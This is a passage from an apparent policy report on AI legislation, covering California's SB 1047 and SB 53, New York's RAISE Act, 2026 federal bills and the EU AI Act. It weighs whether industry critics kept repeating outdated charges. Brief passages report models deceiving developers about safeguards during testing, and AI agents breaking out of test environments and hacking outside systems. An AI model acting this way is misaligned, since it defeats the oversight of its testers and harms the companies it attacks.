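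Pelosi repeated her criticism on 29 August, the day after the Assembly passed the bill. She told KQED that it was "as well-intentioned as it is ill-informed" (*Pelosi Blasts California AI Bill Heading to Newsom's Desk as 'Ill-Informed'*). She named no clause, so it is unclear whether she had an outdated provision in mind. Some supporters of the bill suspected other motives. The blog Astral Codex Ten repeated speculation about Pelosi's investments in AI and about a future contest between Wiener and Pelosi's daughter for Pelosi's seat in Congress. Pelosi denied that her position had anything to do with elections.

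### What Newsom wrote when he vetoed the bill

In his veto message of 29 September, Newsom (2024) did not repeat the most familiar charges against the bill, which concerned jail, startups, open source and the shutdown duty. He accurately described the final version as requiring safeguards from developers of large models and from companies that supplied the computing power, and he correctly named the new board.

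Newsom's main objection was that the bill covered too little. He wrote that by "focusing only on the most expensive and large-scale models", it could give the public a false sense of security, because smaller, specialised models might prove "equally or even more dangerous". Critics had spent months making a different objection, that the bill would reach small developers. Newsom also warned of "curtailing the very innovation that fuels advancement", so he kept the innovation frame in his message, but without the claim about startups that had often accompanied it.

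Newsom also objected that the bill did not consider whether a system made critical decisions or handled sensitive data, and that it applied strict standards to "even the most basic functions" of a large system. This is somewhat misleading, because the bill regulated whether a developer could safely train and release a model and did not set separate standards for each task. But he was right that the duties depended on a model's size and cost instead of its use, and this criticism was close to the industry groups' objection to regulating development.

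Newsom rejected two of the opponents' other arguments. He wrote that California should not wait for a major catastrophe before acting, whereas the industry groups had called the dangers "entirely theoretical" and Ball had wanted lawmakers to wait for known facts. He also thought a California-only approach "may well be warranted", especially if Congress did nothing, although OpenAI and Lofgren had wanted to leave the matter to the federal government.

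Newsom agreed with Lofgren that a law needed a better scientific basis. Her letter of 19 August had complained of the lack of a "sound evidentiary basis", and he wanted rules based on "empirical evidence and science". Lofgren praised the veto in similar terms on the day he issued it. Her letters may have influenced him, but such language is common enough that he could have arrived at it independently.

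### Whether the message gives his real reasons

Less than two weeks earlier, Newsom had given a different account of his concerns. According to the law firm Covington & Burling, on 17 September he worried publicly about the bill's "outsized impact" and its "chilling effect, particularly in the open source community", and also mentioned the competitiveness of California's AI industry. Critics had raised the same concerns, and Wiener had amended the bill to address them a month before Newsom spoke.

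Zvi Mowshowitz, a blogger who supported the bill, concluded that the reasons Newsom gave in his veto message were not his real ones. He argued that extending SB 1047 to smaller models would have made a veto more likely. He thought it more plausible that Newsom feared harm to the industry, gave in to its lobbying or was protecting his presidential ambitions. He also quotes Michael Cohen, another critic of the veto, who pointed out that Newsom could have told Wiener at any time that the bill did not go far enough.

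Newsom's two objections to SB 1047 are consistent, because a law can discourage useful work on large models and still miss dangerous small ones. His office did not usually comment on bills before they reached him, so his silence while the bill was pending was normal. But a year later he signed SB 53, which keeps the same computing threshold. That casts doubt on his objection that SB 1047 covered only large models, since he should have raised it again if the flaw had been decisive.

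Opponents tried to influence Newsom. Lovely reports that Andreessen Horowitz hired one of his closest advisers as a lobbyist. Roll Call (2024) described the critics urging a veto as an "eclectic mix" that included Google, the open-source organisation Mozilla and the eight House Democrats. After the veto, Newsom chose Li as one of three experts to help develop new guardrails for AI, which Zvi took as a sign that Andreessen Horowitz had influenced him. These events show that opponents had access to Newsom and that he respected some of them, but they don't show which argument persuaded him or whether he would have signed the bill if nobody had lobbied him.

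Newsom's veto message is evidence against the simplest version of lock-in, in which the decision-maker still believes an early claim that the amended text no longer supports. It is weaker evidence against a belief echo, the negative attitude that can remain after someone accepts a correction. Newsom might have accepted that the bill did not cover startups, remained uneasy about it and found a different justification. He might equally have studied the final text and disliked it, or wanted to avoid a fight with an important industry in his state. In any of these cases, a governor has good reason to justify a veto on the grounds that will offend the fewest people. Notes from his staff's briefings on the August text would be better evidence, particularly if they recorded his view of the bill before and after he learned what had changed.

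## New bills after the veto: California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act

If the charge of stifling innovation had become attached to Wiener, or to the whole subject of catastrophic AI risk, his next bill, SB 53, should have faced it too. SB 53 had the same computing threshold as SB 1047 and went to the same governor, but it required far less of developers. Newsom signed it on 29 September 2025, exactly a year after vetoing SB 1047. Some of the opponents of 2024 said nothing against SB 53 in public, while others described it much as they had described SB 1047.

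### How SB 53 came about

After the veto, Newsom convened an expert group, the Joint California Policy Working Group on AI Frontier Models, led by Fei-Fei Li, Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, and Jennifer Chayes, a dean at UC Berkeley. The group published a draft report in March 2025 and the final version on 17 June. *WHAT THEY ARE SAYING*, a September 2025 press release from Senator Scott Wiener's office, says the report endorsed no particular bill but promoted a principle of "trust, but verify". It also quotes the group's finding that evidence of models adding to weapons risks had grown in the three months since the draft.

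The report called for transparency requirements and whistleblower protections, according to KQED's *Newsom Signs California AI Transparency Bill Tailored to Meet Tech Industry Tastes*. It did not seriously discuss legal liability, the most controversial part of SB 1047. Transformer points out this omission but still overstates the report's resemblance to the bill when it finds it ironic that the group mostly recommended what Newsom had just vetoed.

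Wiener introduced SB 53 in early 2025, before the report came out, saying that he was watching the group's work closely, and then amended it to "more closely align" with the recommendations (Lima-Strong, 2025, *California Signed A Landmark AI Safety Law. What To Know About SB53*). The amendments added a requirement for independent audits starting in 2030. Shortly before the final votes, legislators deleted that requirement and raised the revenue threshold for large developers from $100 million to $500 million.

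| | SB 1047, final text | SB 53, as signed |
|---|---|---|
| Main duty | Take reasonable care, and do not release a model that poses an unreasonable risk of critical harm | Publish a safety framework, follow it, and report on each new frontier model |
| Liability | The state could sue over harm or an imminent threat | No new liability for harm caused by AI; penalties for breaking the act's own rules |
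| Largest penalty | 10% of the cost of training computation, 30% for later violations | $1 million |
| Outside audits | Every year from 2026 | None |
| Shutdown | Required for models the developer controls | None |
| Incident reports | Within 72 hours | Within 15 days |
| Who is covered | Developers of models above 10^26 operations and $100 million, and of costly modifications | Developers above 10^26 operations, with the main duties only for those with revenue above $500 million |

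The penalties show how much SB 53 differs from SB 1047. SB 1047 covered only models that cost more than $100 million to train, so its cap on a first penalty was always above $10 million. SB 53 caps penalties at $1 million, which is at most 0.2% of a large developer's annual revenue.

SB 53 may have more force than the table suggests. Lily Li, a lawyer quoted by IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, expects consumers to use companies' published safety claims as evidence in lawsuits over deceptive trade practices. Published policies could also help a court decide what counts as reasonable care. SB 53 also includes a duty that SB 1047 did not. A developer must tell the state if a model deceives the developer during testing about how well the safeguards work and the deception materially raises the risk of catastrophe.

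### Who moved and who did not

Anthropic moved furthest among the developers, from cautious approval of SB 1047 to a full endorsement of SB 53. It said the law would set standards it already followed. It also feared that, without such a law, competition would tempt developers to cut back their safety and disclosure programmes. Both reasons are credible, and both suited Anthropic because the law would require little change from it and more from its less careful rivals.

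After the governor signed SB 53, Meta called it "a positive step" and OpenAI said it was "pleased", but Lima-Strong notes that neither company had openly championed the bill. KQED took Meta's statement to mean that other developers had got behind Wiener's effort this time, but praise for a law after it is signed is weak evidence of earlier support. Meta had also announced a super PAC (a committee that can raise and spend unlimited sums on elections) to support candidates in California who favoured the AI industry.

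OpenAI did at least name a change that would satisfy it, which it had not done in its letter on SB 1047. In August its head of global affairs, Chris Lehane, proposed that California treat a developer as compliant if it had signed the EU's code of practice for AI or a safety agreement with a federal agency. Transformer described this as a way to avoid California's rules. Miles Brundage, a policy researcher, suspected that the company simply wanted fewer bills.

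The trade associations' positions hardly changed. CCIA, which represents large technology companies, and the Chamber of Progress both asked Newsom for a veto, although their members include some of the companies that spoke favorably of the law. The California Chamber of Commerce and TechNet also opposed the bill. According to IAPP, the Chamber of Progress said the bill would impose "sweeping restrictions" and "chill" entrepreneurship. This is the best example of opponents repeating an old charge against a bill it doesn't fit. SB 53 restricts very little beyond requiring large companies to keep the promises they publish, and few entrepreneurs' companies reach its $500 million revenue threshold.

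In 2024, a partner at Andreessen Horowitz dismissed Wiener's concessions as "window dressing". A year later, the firm's head of government affairs, Collin McCune, granted that SB 53 had "some thoughtful provisions that account for the distinct needs of startups". But he objected that it still regulated how companies develop the technology, which risked "squeezing out startups, slowing innovation, and entrenching the biggest players". The firm had recognized which companies the bill covered, but it kept its most basic objection and its prediction that startups would suffer. No clause in the bill contradicts that prediction, though it is hard to see how a disclosure law for large companies would squeeze out small ones.

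The Silicon Valley Leadership Group, another opponent, said after the signing that it would work to spare "the most innovative companies in the world" from undue burdens. That concern fits a law aimed at the largest developers better than the worry about budding coders does.

Dean Ball, who had called SB 1047 an effort to strangle AI, gave SB 53 a 75% chance of becoming law. He doubted that the bill would reassure ordinary Americans, but told Transformer that this "doesn't mean the bill isn't worth doing".

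### New framing or weaker duties?

Wiener changed the presentation of the second bill almost as much as its contents. His office said SB 53 followed the advice of the governor's own experts and wrote companies' voluntary commitments into law. Its press release quoted several startup founders in favour, along with the head of the Omidyar Network, a philanthropic organisation, who said that smart guardrails "don't slow innovation—they supercharge it". Li's role on the working group may also have helped, since critics of the first bill had relied on Li's authority.

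The order of events in 2025 helps a little to separate the two influences. According to Transformer, companies were already making most of their complaints in Wiener's office instead of in newspapers while the audit requirement was still in the bill. Removing that requirement therefore can't explain why they had been quieter, but the absence of liability could, and so could the governor's stake in the report. Trade associations still asked for a veto after legislators deleted the audits and exempted more companies.

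The companies' complaints had also changed. They had stopped warning of jail and of liability for misuse, and objected instead to paperwork, the exposure of trade secrets and a patchwork of state laws. These complaints at least concern things SB 53 does, although it lets companies redact what they publish. Opponents stuck on their first impression of Wiener's work would have kept warning of jail.

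Weaker duties therefore probably explain most of the difference among companies. The same trade associations objected again, but more quietly, as one would expect if they oppose any state law and spend according to what is at stake. Nathan Calvin of Encode, a group that sponsored SB 53, was less charitable: "Some of these folks are just never going to be happy."

Newsom's reasons for signing SB 53 are harder to determine. The bill met his earlier objections about evidence, but rejecting the advice of a panel his own office had set up would also have been embarrassing. The bill's origin may have mattered as much as its contents. A survey experiment could separate these two effects among voters by showing them the duties from either SB 1047 or SB 53, introduced as either Wiener's second attempt or the recommendations of the governor's experts.

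### New York's RAISE Act and the campaign against Alex Bores

New York's legislature passed the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act in June 2025, while California was still amending SB 53. That version was closer to SB 1047 and would have barred developers from releasing a frontier model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm, with penalties of up to $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the act that December after legislators agreed to bring it close to SB 53. They dropped that ban, limited the act's duties to developers with more than $500 million in revenue, and cut the maximum penalties to $1 million and $3 million.

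By then the bill's opponents had begun to target its sponsor, state Assembly member Alex Bores, who was running for Congress in Manhattan. Leading the Future, a super PAC backed by Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI co-founder Greg Brockman, announced in November 2025 that it would try to defeat him. Its leaders argued that the RAISE Act was part of a patchwork of state laws that would slow American progress and help China. Opponents of SB 1047 had used the same arguments in 2024.

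The campaign continued after Hochul's changes. Four days before the Democratic primary, *How a New York Primary Wound Up at the Center* (Nichols, 2026) still described a "brutal (and super-expensive) battle" over technology. Janssen (2026) identified the AI industry as the spender in the headline *The AI Industry Is Spending an Insane Amount*. On 23 June 2026, Bores lost the primary to Micah Lasher, another Assembly member (CBS News, *Assemblyman Micah Lasher wins crowded Democratic House primary in NY-12*).

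The super PAC's spending against the act's sponsor fits self-interest better than a stubborn belief about the text, so it would be a mistake to treat it as lock-in. Donors can know that legislators have weakened an act and still want its sponsor to lose, because the defeat warns other legislators against trying something similar. Donors who object on principle to state regulation of AI would also have had no reason to stop, since New York still had a law.

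The result is even weaker evidence about voters. Lasher won a crowded race for an open seat, and a group that targets a candidate because of AI can campaign on any other subject. Without a survey asking voters what they had heard about the RAISE Act, nobody can tell whether the charge against it lost Bores votes.

### The federal bills of 2026

In Congress, the main dispute has been over preemption, in which a federal law overrides state laws. In June 2026, Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, released a draft that would have blocked state rules on AI model development for three years (Roll Call, *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws*, 2026). Public Knowledge, a consumer advocacy group, objected to how much state law the draft would override but offered to work with the sponsors.

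The rewritten bill, the FRONTIER Act, followed in July. It overrode state law only on the catastrophic risks it addressed, and left states their authority over child safety, privacy and consumer protection. According to Rep. Lori Trahan's office, this resolved Public Knowledge's central concern, and the group now supports the bill. Nat Purser of AVERI, another early critic, called the bill the strongest AI safety proposal to date in a statement reproduced by Capitol Releases.

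Sponsors naturally publicise the critics they win over, and not everyone was satisfied. The advocacy group ARI titled its assessment *FRONTIER Act Improves on Prior Proposal, but Requires Critical Changes* (2026). Still, the critics who were won over had named a provision, the sponsors narrowed it, and the critics changed their position within weeks. The first draft had not turned them against the bill permanently, but they had wanted some federal law from the start, which made them easier to win over than a trade association that wants none.

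The sponsors also tried to preempt the argument about startups. Representative Scott Franklin, a Republican sponsor, said the bill covered only a handful of companies, "not the startups and innovators", according to Capitol Releases. He was nearly right, since the blog post *Congress moves at tech pace* explains that the requirements for audits and published safety frameworks applied to developers with $50 million in revenue and $1 billion in AI development spending over three years. But any developer that trained a model with more than 10^26 operations would have had to file transparency and incident reports, regardless of its revenue.

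*September 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) describes a month in which companies disclosed that AI agents had breached outside systems during testing, Anthropic and OpenAI pledged to slow development, and AI executives signed a safety accord with President Trump. Republican senators nevertheless blocked attempts to fast-track two AI safety bills. These events might make a politician more open to regulation for reasons unrelated to how anyone had described a bill.

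The warning about small companies came back in October, when David Sacks said that a federal bill drafted by a developer, Anthropic, reached too far. Anthropic had been circulating the draft to lawmakers. Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach*, judged it much weaker than the FRONTIER Act, and safety advocates thought its requirements were too weak. Wiener had nothing to do with it, so the charge doesn't depend on his authorship or on especially strict duties. However, Sacks was objecting to the draft's low computing threshold, not just repeating an old criticism of SB 1047.

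*The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares three more ambitious proposals that were before Congress by 4 December 2026. All three would create a regulator in the Commerce Department and let the government block dangerous models.

Trahan's revised FRONTIER Act is the least prescriptive and sets no binding federal safety standards. Obernolte has not formally joined it, although Trahan says they are still talking. Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require approval before a developer could release an advanced model. The SAFE AI Act, still a discussion draft, would place government evaluators inside companies and make developers liable for unintended actions by their models against other people. It would also let officials limit how quickly developers increase their models' capabilities. It is the only one of the three with a Republican sponsor, Representative Celeste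 Maloy, and most of its provisions would take effect after 18 months.

Supporters have reused their language at least as freely as opponents. Wiener promised "commonsense guardrails", and the following year Schiff's office promised "commonsense regulations" in a release carried by Targeted News Service. The sponsors of the SAFE AI Act refer more to recent events. In a statement from her office, Rep. Sara Jacobs, a Democrat, pointed to models that had broken out of test environments and hacked other companies, and called the proposal "a floor – not a ceiling" for state laws.

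Opponents have concentrated on that last point. In *The Good, the Bad, and the Uncertain*, written for the libertarian Cato Institute about a different federal proposal, Londono (2026) argued that a federal law must override state laws because a patchwork is "costly, confusing, and self-defeating". CCIA was arguing for a single national rulebook at the end of November, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026). The patchwork argument dates from 2024, when OpenAI used it against SB 1047, but it still applies to all three bills as written because none of them would override stronger state laws.

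Some criticisms that were false in 2024 would be true now. SB 1047 never required a licence, but the MONITOR Act would require the equivalent of one.

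## The EU AI Act: concessions, and the charge that it stifles innovation

California decided on SB 1047 in under eight months, whereas the EU has been writing and revising its AI Act since 2021. Critics have warned throughout that the law will hold back European AI. Lawmakers made concessions several times, so critics repeatedly had to respond to getting part of what they wanted.

The Act sorts AI systems by risk. It bans a few uses, such as social scoring, and imposes detailed duties on "high-risk" systems. A system can be high-risk because it is a safety component of a regulated product, such as a lift or a medical device, or because it has a listed purpose, such as assessing students. Some other systems have only transparency duties, and the rest have none. The Commission's proposal contained only these tiers. According to the European Parliament's research service, the Parliament and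 the Council later added a chapter on general-purpose models, such as those behind ChatGPT. In 2023 most people in the debate called these models "foundation models".

### What businesses wanted before there was a proposal

The Commission held a public consultation in 2020, a year before it proposed the law. *AI Regulation in the European Union* (Tallberg, Lundgren and Geith, 2023) analysed 505 submissions from companies, campaign groups, research institutes and other organisations. Every type of organisation had concerns about AI and supported some mandatory rules. Businesses were less worried than the others and wanted laxer rules, and this difference was larger in countries with stronger commercial AI sectors.

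Nobody could have been reacting to an early description of the Act, because it did not exist yet. The link with the strength of the local AI industry suggests self-interest, although companies in those countries may also have known more about the cost of compliance. Businesses would probably have pressed for looser rules regardless of how the proposal was first presented.

### The €31 billion estimate

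In July 2021, three months after the Commission published its proposal, *How Much Will the Artificial Intelligence Act Cost Europe?* (Mueller, 2021) gave critics figures to support their warning. It forecast that the Act would cost the European economy €31 billion over five years and cut AI investment by almost 20%. Mueller worked for the Center for Data Innovation, a US think tank that Haataja and Bryson, in *What costs should we expect from the EU's AI Act?*, call "a high-profile US lobbyist". According to ITIF's summary of the paper (2021), the estimate left out unquantifiable costs, such as entrepreneurs moving abroad.

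Mueller had drawn on a study that CEPS, a research institute in Brussels, carried out with two partners for the Commission. That September, CEPS's *Clarifying the costs for the EU’s AI Act* (2021) rejected the €31 billion figure as a gross exaggeration. CEPS had estimated that complying would add 17% to the cost of a high-risk system if the company did not already meet any of the requirements. Mueller had apparently applied the 17% to all AI investment in Europe, but the main duties cover only high-risk systems, which CEPS assumed were 10% of the total and the Commission put at between 5% and 15%. Correcting this error alone would reduce the figure to about €3 billion. The cost would be lower still because many companies already do some of what the Act requires, such as checking that their systems are accurate.

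CEPS was defending its own work and admitted that researchers could reasonably dispute the 10% assumption, but its objection to the arithmetic is sound. Tech Monitor reported that the Commission also called the estimate flawed, while the think tank behind it stood by the figure.

Critics were still using Mueller's figures almost five years later. In March 2026, Cecilia Bonefeld-Dahl, who heads the technology trade association DIGITALEUROPE, wrote in *€31bn cost on Europe's Innovators* (2026) that compliance costs could reduce AI investment by 20%. The €31 billion appears only in the headline, so an editor may have added it. In May, DIGITALEUROPE's press release *AI omnibus* (2026) repeated the "near-20%" figure and cited the 2021 paper. It accurately said that the reduction "had previously been projected", but did not mention that the projection concerned a draft the EU had since rewritten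 or that CEPS had disputed the paper's calculations.

This is how a corrected claim stays in circulation, but it does not establish lock-in. DIGITALEUROPE had other reasons for its position, including its own estimate that the Act costs €3.3 billion a year, or about €16.5 billion over five years. That is roughly half of Mueller's total and several times what CEPS's assumption implies. If DIGITALEUROPE believed its own figure, it would have wanted changes to the Act even without Mueller's paper.

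### Foundation models in 2023

In June 2023 the Parliament adopted a version of the Act with rules for foundation models. Business leaders replied that month with *Artificial Intelligence* (2023), an open letter to the EU institutions. The letter had more than 150 signatories (Shin, 2023, *Over 150 top execs fear Europe will create a ‘critical productivity gap’*). They included the heads of Siemens and Renault, the three founders of the French AI company Mistral, and Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist.

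They warned that companies would move abroad, investors would withdraw and Europe would fall behind the US. But they wrote that some duties "must be enforced", including safety testing before a model's release, labels on AI-generated content and care in developing models. They opposed detailed regulation of foundation models regardless of how the models are used. They wanted the law to set out broad principles and leave the rest to an expert EU body.

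The governments of France, Germany and Italy took a similar position in November. In their joint paper, *An innovation-friendly approach based on European values for the AI Act* (2023), they wrote that they had welcomed the Commission's proposal from the beginning. But for foundation models they wanted "mandatory self-regulation through codes of conduct", with no penalties at first, according to Inquirer's *Germany, France, Italy reach pact on future AI regulation* (2023). Developers would publish model cards describing each model's capabilities and limits. Germany's digital minister, Volker Wissing, told Reuters that Europe could compete in "the top AI league" only if it regulated what people do with AI instead of AI itself.

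Mistral and the German developer Aleph Alpha had pressed for this change. Negotiators had been moving towards a compromise with stricter rules for more powerful models. Agence Europe's *France, Germany and Italy unite to oppose rules on foundation models* called the paper a U-turn that made that compromise less likely.

The three governments also rejected an earlier plan to apply the code of conduct only to the largest providers, most of them American. Critics of SB 1047 would have welcomed such a concession to smaller companies. But according to The Decoder's *France, Germany and Italy join forces to propose unified AI regulation*, the governments feared that exempting smaller European providers would make customers trust them less.

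### What the December 2023 compromise conceded

Negotiators kept binding rules for general-purpose models in December 2023 but made them light for most developers. All developers of these models must have a copyright policy and publish a summary of their training data, and most must also document their models. Only developers of models with "systemic risk", which the Act presumes above a computing threshold, must test for serious risks, reduce them and report incidents. Open-source developers are exempt from most of the documentation duties unless their model poses systemic risk. The Act also exempts AI developed solely for scientific research.

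The executives had asked for broad principles and did not get them. But the compromise was less demanding than their letter in one respect, because they had endorsed safety testing for new models generally and the Act requires it only for the most powerful general-purpose models. Arda (2024), in *Taxonomy to Regulation*, criticised the exceptions for open-source models and the high threshold for systemic risk as gaps that lawmakers should close.

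France, Germany and Italy did not get the self-regulation they wanted, but they voted for the final law in 2024. The compromise may have partly met their objection. They also had reasons to avoid blocking a flagship EU law after almost three years of negotiation, so the vote doesn't show that they had stopped worrying about innovation.

### The calls for delay in 2025

The political setting changed after the Act became law. Mario Draghi, former president of the European Central Bank, published a report on Europe's weak competitiveness in September 2024, and that November EU leaders called for a "simplification revolution". AlgoSoc's *Governments want to ease AI regulation for innovation, but do citizens agree?* (2025) also blames this change on pressure from the Trump administration and large technology companies. It counts 62 mentions of innovation in the Commission's 25-page AI plan from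 2025, which called for simpler rules that would be "workable in practice".

Draghi later proposed suspending the rules for high-risk systems, according to Silicon Continent's *Why is the AI Act so hard to kill?*. In July 2025 the heads of more than 40 European companies, including Mistral, asked for a two-year pause that would also have covered general-purpose models.

By then they could argue, as nobody could have in 2021, that the EU's official technical standards did not exist. A company that follows these standards can presume that it complies with the Act. The European standards bodies had missed a deadline in April 2025 and the next one that August. The first standard, on quality management, appeared only in October 2026, and the Parliament's research service reported that the rest were still under development.

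The new objection had a factual basis, because the standards were late and companies would have had to comply without them. Replacing one objection with another can still be a sign that neither was the critics' real reason, and some companies may have been glad of the excuse.

### The code of practice

The rules for general-purpose models took effect in August 2025, a month after the Commission published a voluntary code of practice to help developers follow them. The code resembled what the three governments had wanted in 2023, except that it was backed by binding law.

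Mistral agreed to sign the code in the same month that it asked for a pause. OpenAI, Google and Anthropic also signed. Meta refused, saying the code created legal uncertainty and included measures that went beyond the Act. Mistral's founders and Meta's LeCun had signed the same letter two years earlier, so a shared early description of the law did not lead the two companies to respond the same way later.

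Signing the code is only modest evidence of approval, because it gives developers a simpler way to show that they comply. OpenAI valued the code enough to suggest that California accept it in place of the state's own rules. The code still leaves some uncertainty. The Parliament's research service notes that only official standards create a presumption of compliance, and as of October 2026 the Commission had not requested any for general-purpose models.

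### The Digital Omnibus

In November 2025 the Commission proposed the Digital Omnibus on AI, a set of amendments to the Act. Members of the European Parliament backed their negotiating position by 569 votes to 45, with 23 abstentions, according to the Parliament's March 2026 press release *Artificial Intelligence Act*. Negotiators for the Parliament and the Council reached a deal on 7 May, and the Parliament approved the final text in June by 423 votes to 57, with 174 abstentions. The totals do not show whether the additional abstainers thought the changes went too far or not far enough.

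Industry groups had made specific requests, which can be compared with the result. The Council of the EU's press release on the final adoption of 29 June, *Artificial Intelligence*, lists most of the changes.

| What industry groups wanted | What the EU adopted |
|---|---|
| More time before the high-risk rules apply | Delay to December 2027, or August 2028 for AI in regulated products |
| Machinery covered only by its own safety law | Yes, although the Commission can add AI requirements under that law |
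| The same treatment for medical devices | No, but the Commission can limit the Act where similar requirements overlap |
| No registration of systems judged not to be high-risk | No |
| Twelve more months to mark and label AI-generated content | Four more months to add machine-readable marks, for systems on the market before August 2026 |

The EU also extended some exemptions for small businesses to somewhat larger ones. It narrowed the definition of a safety component, so AI that only assists users or improves a product's performance is not automatically high-risk if its failure would not endanger anyone. But it also made the Act stricter by banning systems that generate child sexual abuse material or sexual images of identifiable people without their consent.

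Most of the Act's remaining rules took effect on 2 August 2026, when enforcement began, and the new ban followed on 2 December. The high-risk duties, which caused most of the complaints in 2026, will not take effect for another year.

### How the critics responded

DIGITALEUROPE called the deal "a major win for Europe's manufacturers" and added, "This is what happens when legislators listen to industry". But it kept pressing for relief for medical devices, which lawmakers had not granted. Bonefeld-Dahl had asked for relief for both industries in March.

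CCIA Europe, whose American parent had asked Newsom to veto SB 53, was much less generous in *AI Omnibus* (2026). It welcomed the delay but called it "the bare minimum", and it described the improvements as minimal, citing provisions such as the registration requirement. It also warned that AI companies would have almost no time to meet the transparency rules by 2 August, but did not mention the December date for marking content from existing systems. According to Taylor Wessing's *The EU Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), CCIA Europe and the Business Software Alliance thought the deal did little to reduce the burden beyond the delay and the machinery exemption. That reading is defensible, although those two changes were large.

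Roland Busch, the head of Siemens, changed his position least. He had signed the 2023 letter, and his company makes factory equipment, so it probably benefits from the machinery exemption. trend.at's *Siemens-Chef warnt vor zu viel Regulierung bei KI* (2026) reports that in August 2026 he still said regulation must not slow AI development. His reason was now that Europe legislates too slowly. He guessed that passing an AI Act took two years, in which time models might advance six or eight times, though the Act actually took more than three years. No change to the Act's contents could resolve that complaint. The published account of the interview doesn't mention the exemption, so Busch may have discounted it or not been asked about it.

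Some critics moved on to another law. Three days after the deal, Euronews published *Imperfect AI omnibus arrives, all eyes turn to Digital Omnibus* (2026), an industry-friendly group's opinion piece that focused on separate proposals about data use. Raposo, who wanted deeper changes to the Act, concluded that Brussels had only gained time.

Politicians were divided in much the same way. *AI Omnibus* (Szczepanski, 2026) reports that the centre-right EPP welcomed the compromise, the liberal Renew group wanted more simplification, and the right-wing Patriots for Europe still saw excessive regulation.

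The amendments also drew opposition from people who wanted stricter rules. Amnesty International's *EU*, a joint statement with other rights groups, urged the Parliament and member states to reject a deal that "weakens the AI Act" and "emboldens industry lobbying". Reuters (2026) reported that some critics thought Europe was caving in to Big Tech. The Transparency Coalition had reacted similarly to the August amendments in California.

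### Can anything refute the charge?

The claim that the Act will hold back European AI, like the warning that SB 53 might drive AI companies out of California, is a prediction that the text of the law cannot disprove, so repeating it is not a sign of lock-in. However often lawmakers reduce the Act's burden, a critic can still reply that the remaining burden is too heavy.

Investment data could eventually confirm or refute the prediction, but the figures above are all forecasts. Bonefeld-Dahl notes that Europe attracts only 7.5% of the world's AI investment. The high-risk duties cannot have caused that directly, because they do not apply yet, but some investors may have stayed away because they expected the duties to take effect.

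She estimates that a company with 50 workers and one high-risk product would initially pay between €320,000 and €600,000, followed by up to €150,000 a year. The €320,000 figure comes from the study for the Commission, and the €600,000 figure comes from a 2025 study by the German AI Association, whose chief executive and chairman both signed the 2023 letter.

Both figures are probably too high for many of the companies Bonefeld-Dahl has in mind. CEPS estimated that setting up a new quality management system would cost €193,000 to €330,000, but only for a company without one. She argues that makers of machines and medical devices already follow the world's strictest safety rules. If so, many of them should already have such a system.

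She also describes a manufacturer whose night-time production kept stopping because animals set off the safety barriers. The company developed an AI camera to tell animals from people, but abandoned the project after looking at what the Act would require. She does not name the company, so nobody can check the story, but it is the kind of harm that critics had predicted, and the machinery exemption might now prevent it. She is much less convincing when she claims that each of the 300 apps a carmaker's employees build every week could count as a new generative AI model, because the Act distinguishes between a model and a system built on top of it.

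The complaint about overlapping laws has support from a source with less at stake. *Interplay between the AI Act and the EU digital legislative framework* (Graux, Garstka and colleagues, 2025), a study for the European Parliament, concluded that the EU's digital laws are each well targeted but together create significant complexity. Amending one law can only partly solve that problem.

### Why the charge became more effective after 2024

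The EU passed the Act in 2024 despite the €31 billion estimate, the executives' letter and the objections of its three largest economies. It relaxed the rules two years later, after the Draghi report and the change of government in Washington. The timing suggests that these later events mattered more than the first description of the Act, which, if decisive, should have done the most damage while the law was new. Constant repetition of that description may still have made the rules easier to relax. Newman (2026), in *Deal over EU's AI omnibus package represents political victory for business*, doubts that Draghi, when he published his report, expected the AI Act to become a target.

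Officials also began to use the critics' language. Arba Kokalari, one of the two members who led the Omnibus through the Parliament, said they were "pressing the pause button on the AI Act" and reducing red tape so that technology companies would stay in Europe. The other, Michael McNamara, described the same amendments as preserving the Act's structure and protecting people. Kokalari's description is an elite cue in favour of the critics because it came from someone responsible for the law. Industry groups then had little reason to stop saying that the Act stifles innovation, since the charge was getting results.

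The Omnibus exempted machinery but left medical devices under the Act, which makes the competing explanations easier to test. Researchers could compare what the two industries say about the law over the next few years. If machinery makers stop objecting while medical device makers continue, the opposition depended on the rules that applied to each industry. If both keep objecting, loyalty to other businesses or a lasting impression of the Act would be a more likely explanation. Busch's interview is a small early sign of the second outcome, but Siemens also sells products outside the exemption.

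### Governments and the public

European governments have become more willing to ease the rules, but there is little sign that the public wanted this. In April 2025, AlgoSoc, a Dutch research programme, surveyed 6,961 people in Denmark, the Netherlands, Brazil, Japan, South Africa and the United States. Respondents in all six countries generally opposed letting companies develop AI without government restrictions and wanted governments to decide when AI is safe. Asked which aspects of life AI rules should protect, they put human rights first. Similarly, in Lundgren and Tallberg's experiment, respondents, including those in Germany, tended to prefer rules aimed at safety to rules aimed at innovation.

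The survey also gives critics of the Act some support. Respondents wanted governments to regulate only high-risk AI, which is close to what the three governments argued when they opposed rules for foundation models. Many had mixed feelings about how to regulate.

Only two of the six countries are in the EU, and both are small, wealthy and northern, so the results may not hold for Europe as a whole. Respondents rated general statements that did not mention costs to companies. They answered seven months before the Commission proposed the Omnibus, and the survey did not cover a delay to the high-risk rules or an exemption for machinery.

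## Compute thresholds and reporting rules

SB 1047 and the EU AI Act both use training computation to identify the models that need the closest attention. Some critics repeat the familiar warning about innovation, saying the thresholds will catch startups. Others say computation is a poor measure of danger, and a disclosure by Anthropic in December 2026 has strengthened their argument.

### Why regulators count operations

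Heim and Koessler (2024), in *Training Compute Thresholds*, called training computation the most suitable measure then available for deciding which general-purpose models deserve a regulator's attention. Its main advantage is that a developer can estimate it before training begins, but can test a model's abilities only once the model exists. The figure costs little to calculate, and a cloud provider can check it without learning the developer's secrets. Because computation costs money, a high threshold also leaves out small companies.

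The amount of computation used to train a model is indirectly linked to danger. Researchers have found regular relationships, called scaling laws, between training computation and how well a model predicts its data. Models that predict better tend to have wider abilities, some of which, such as hacking, can do harm.

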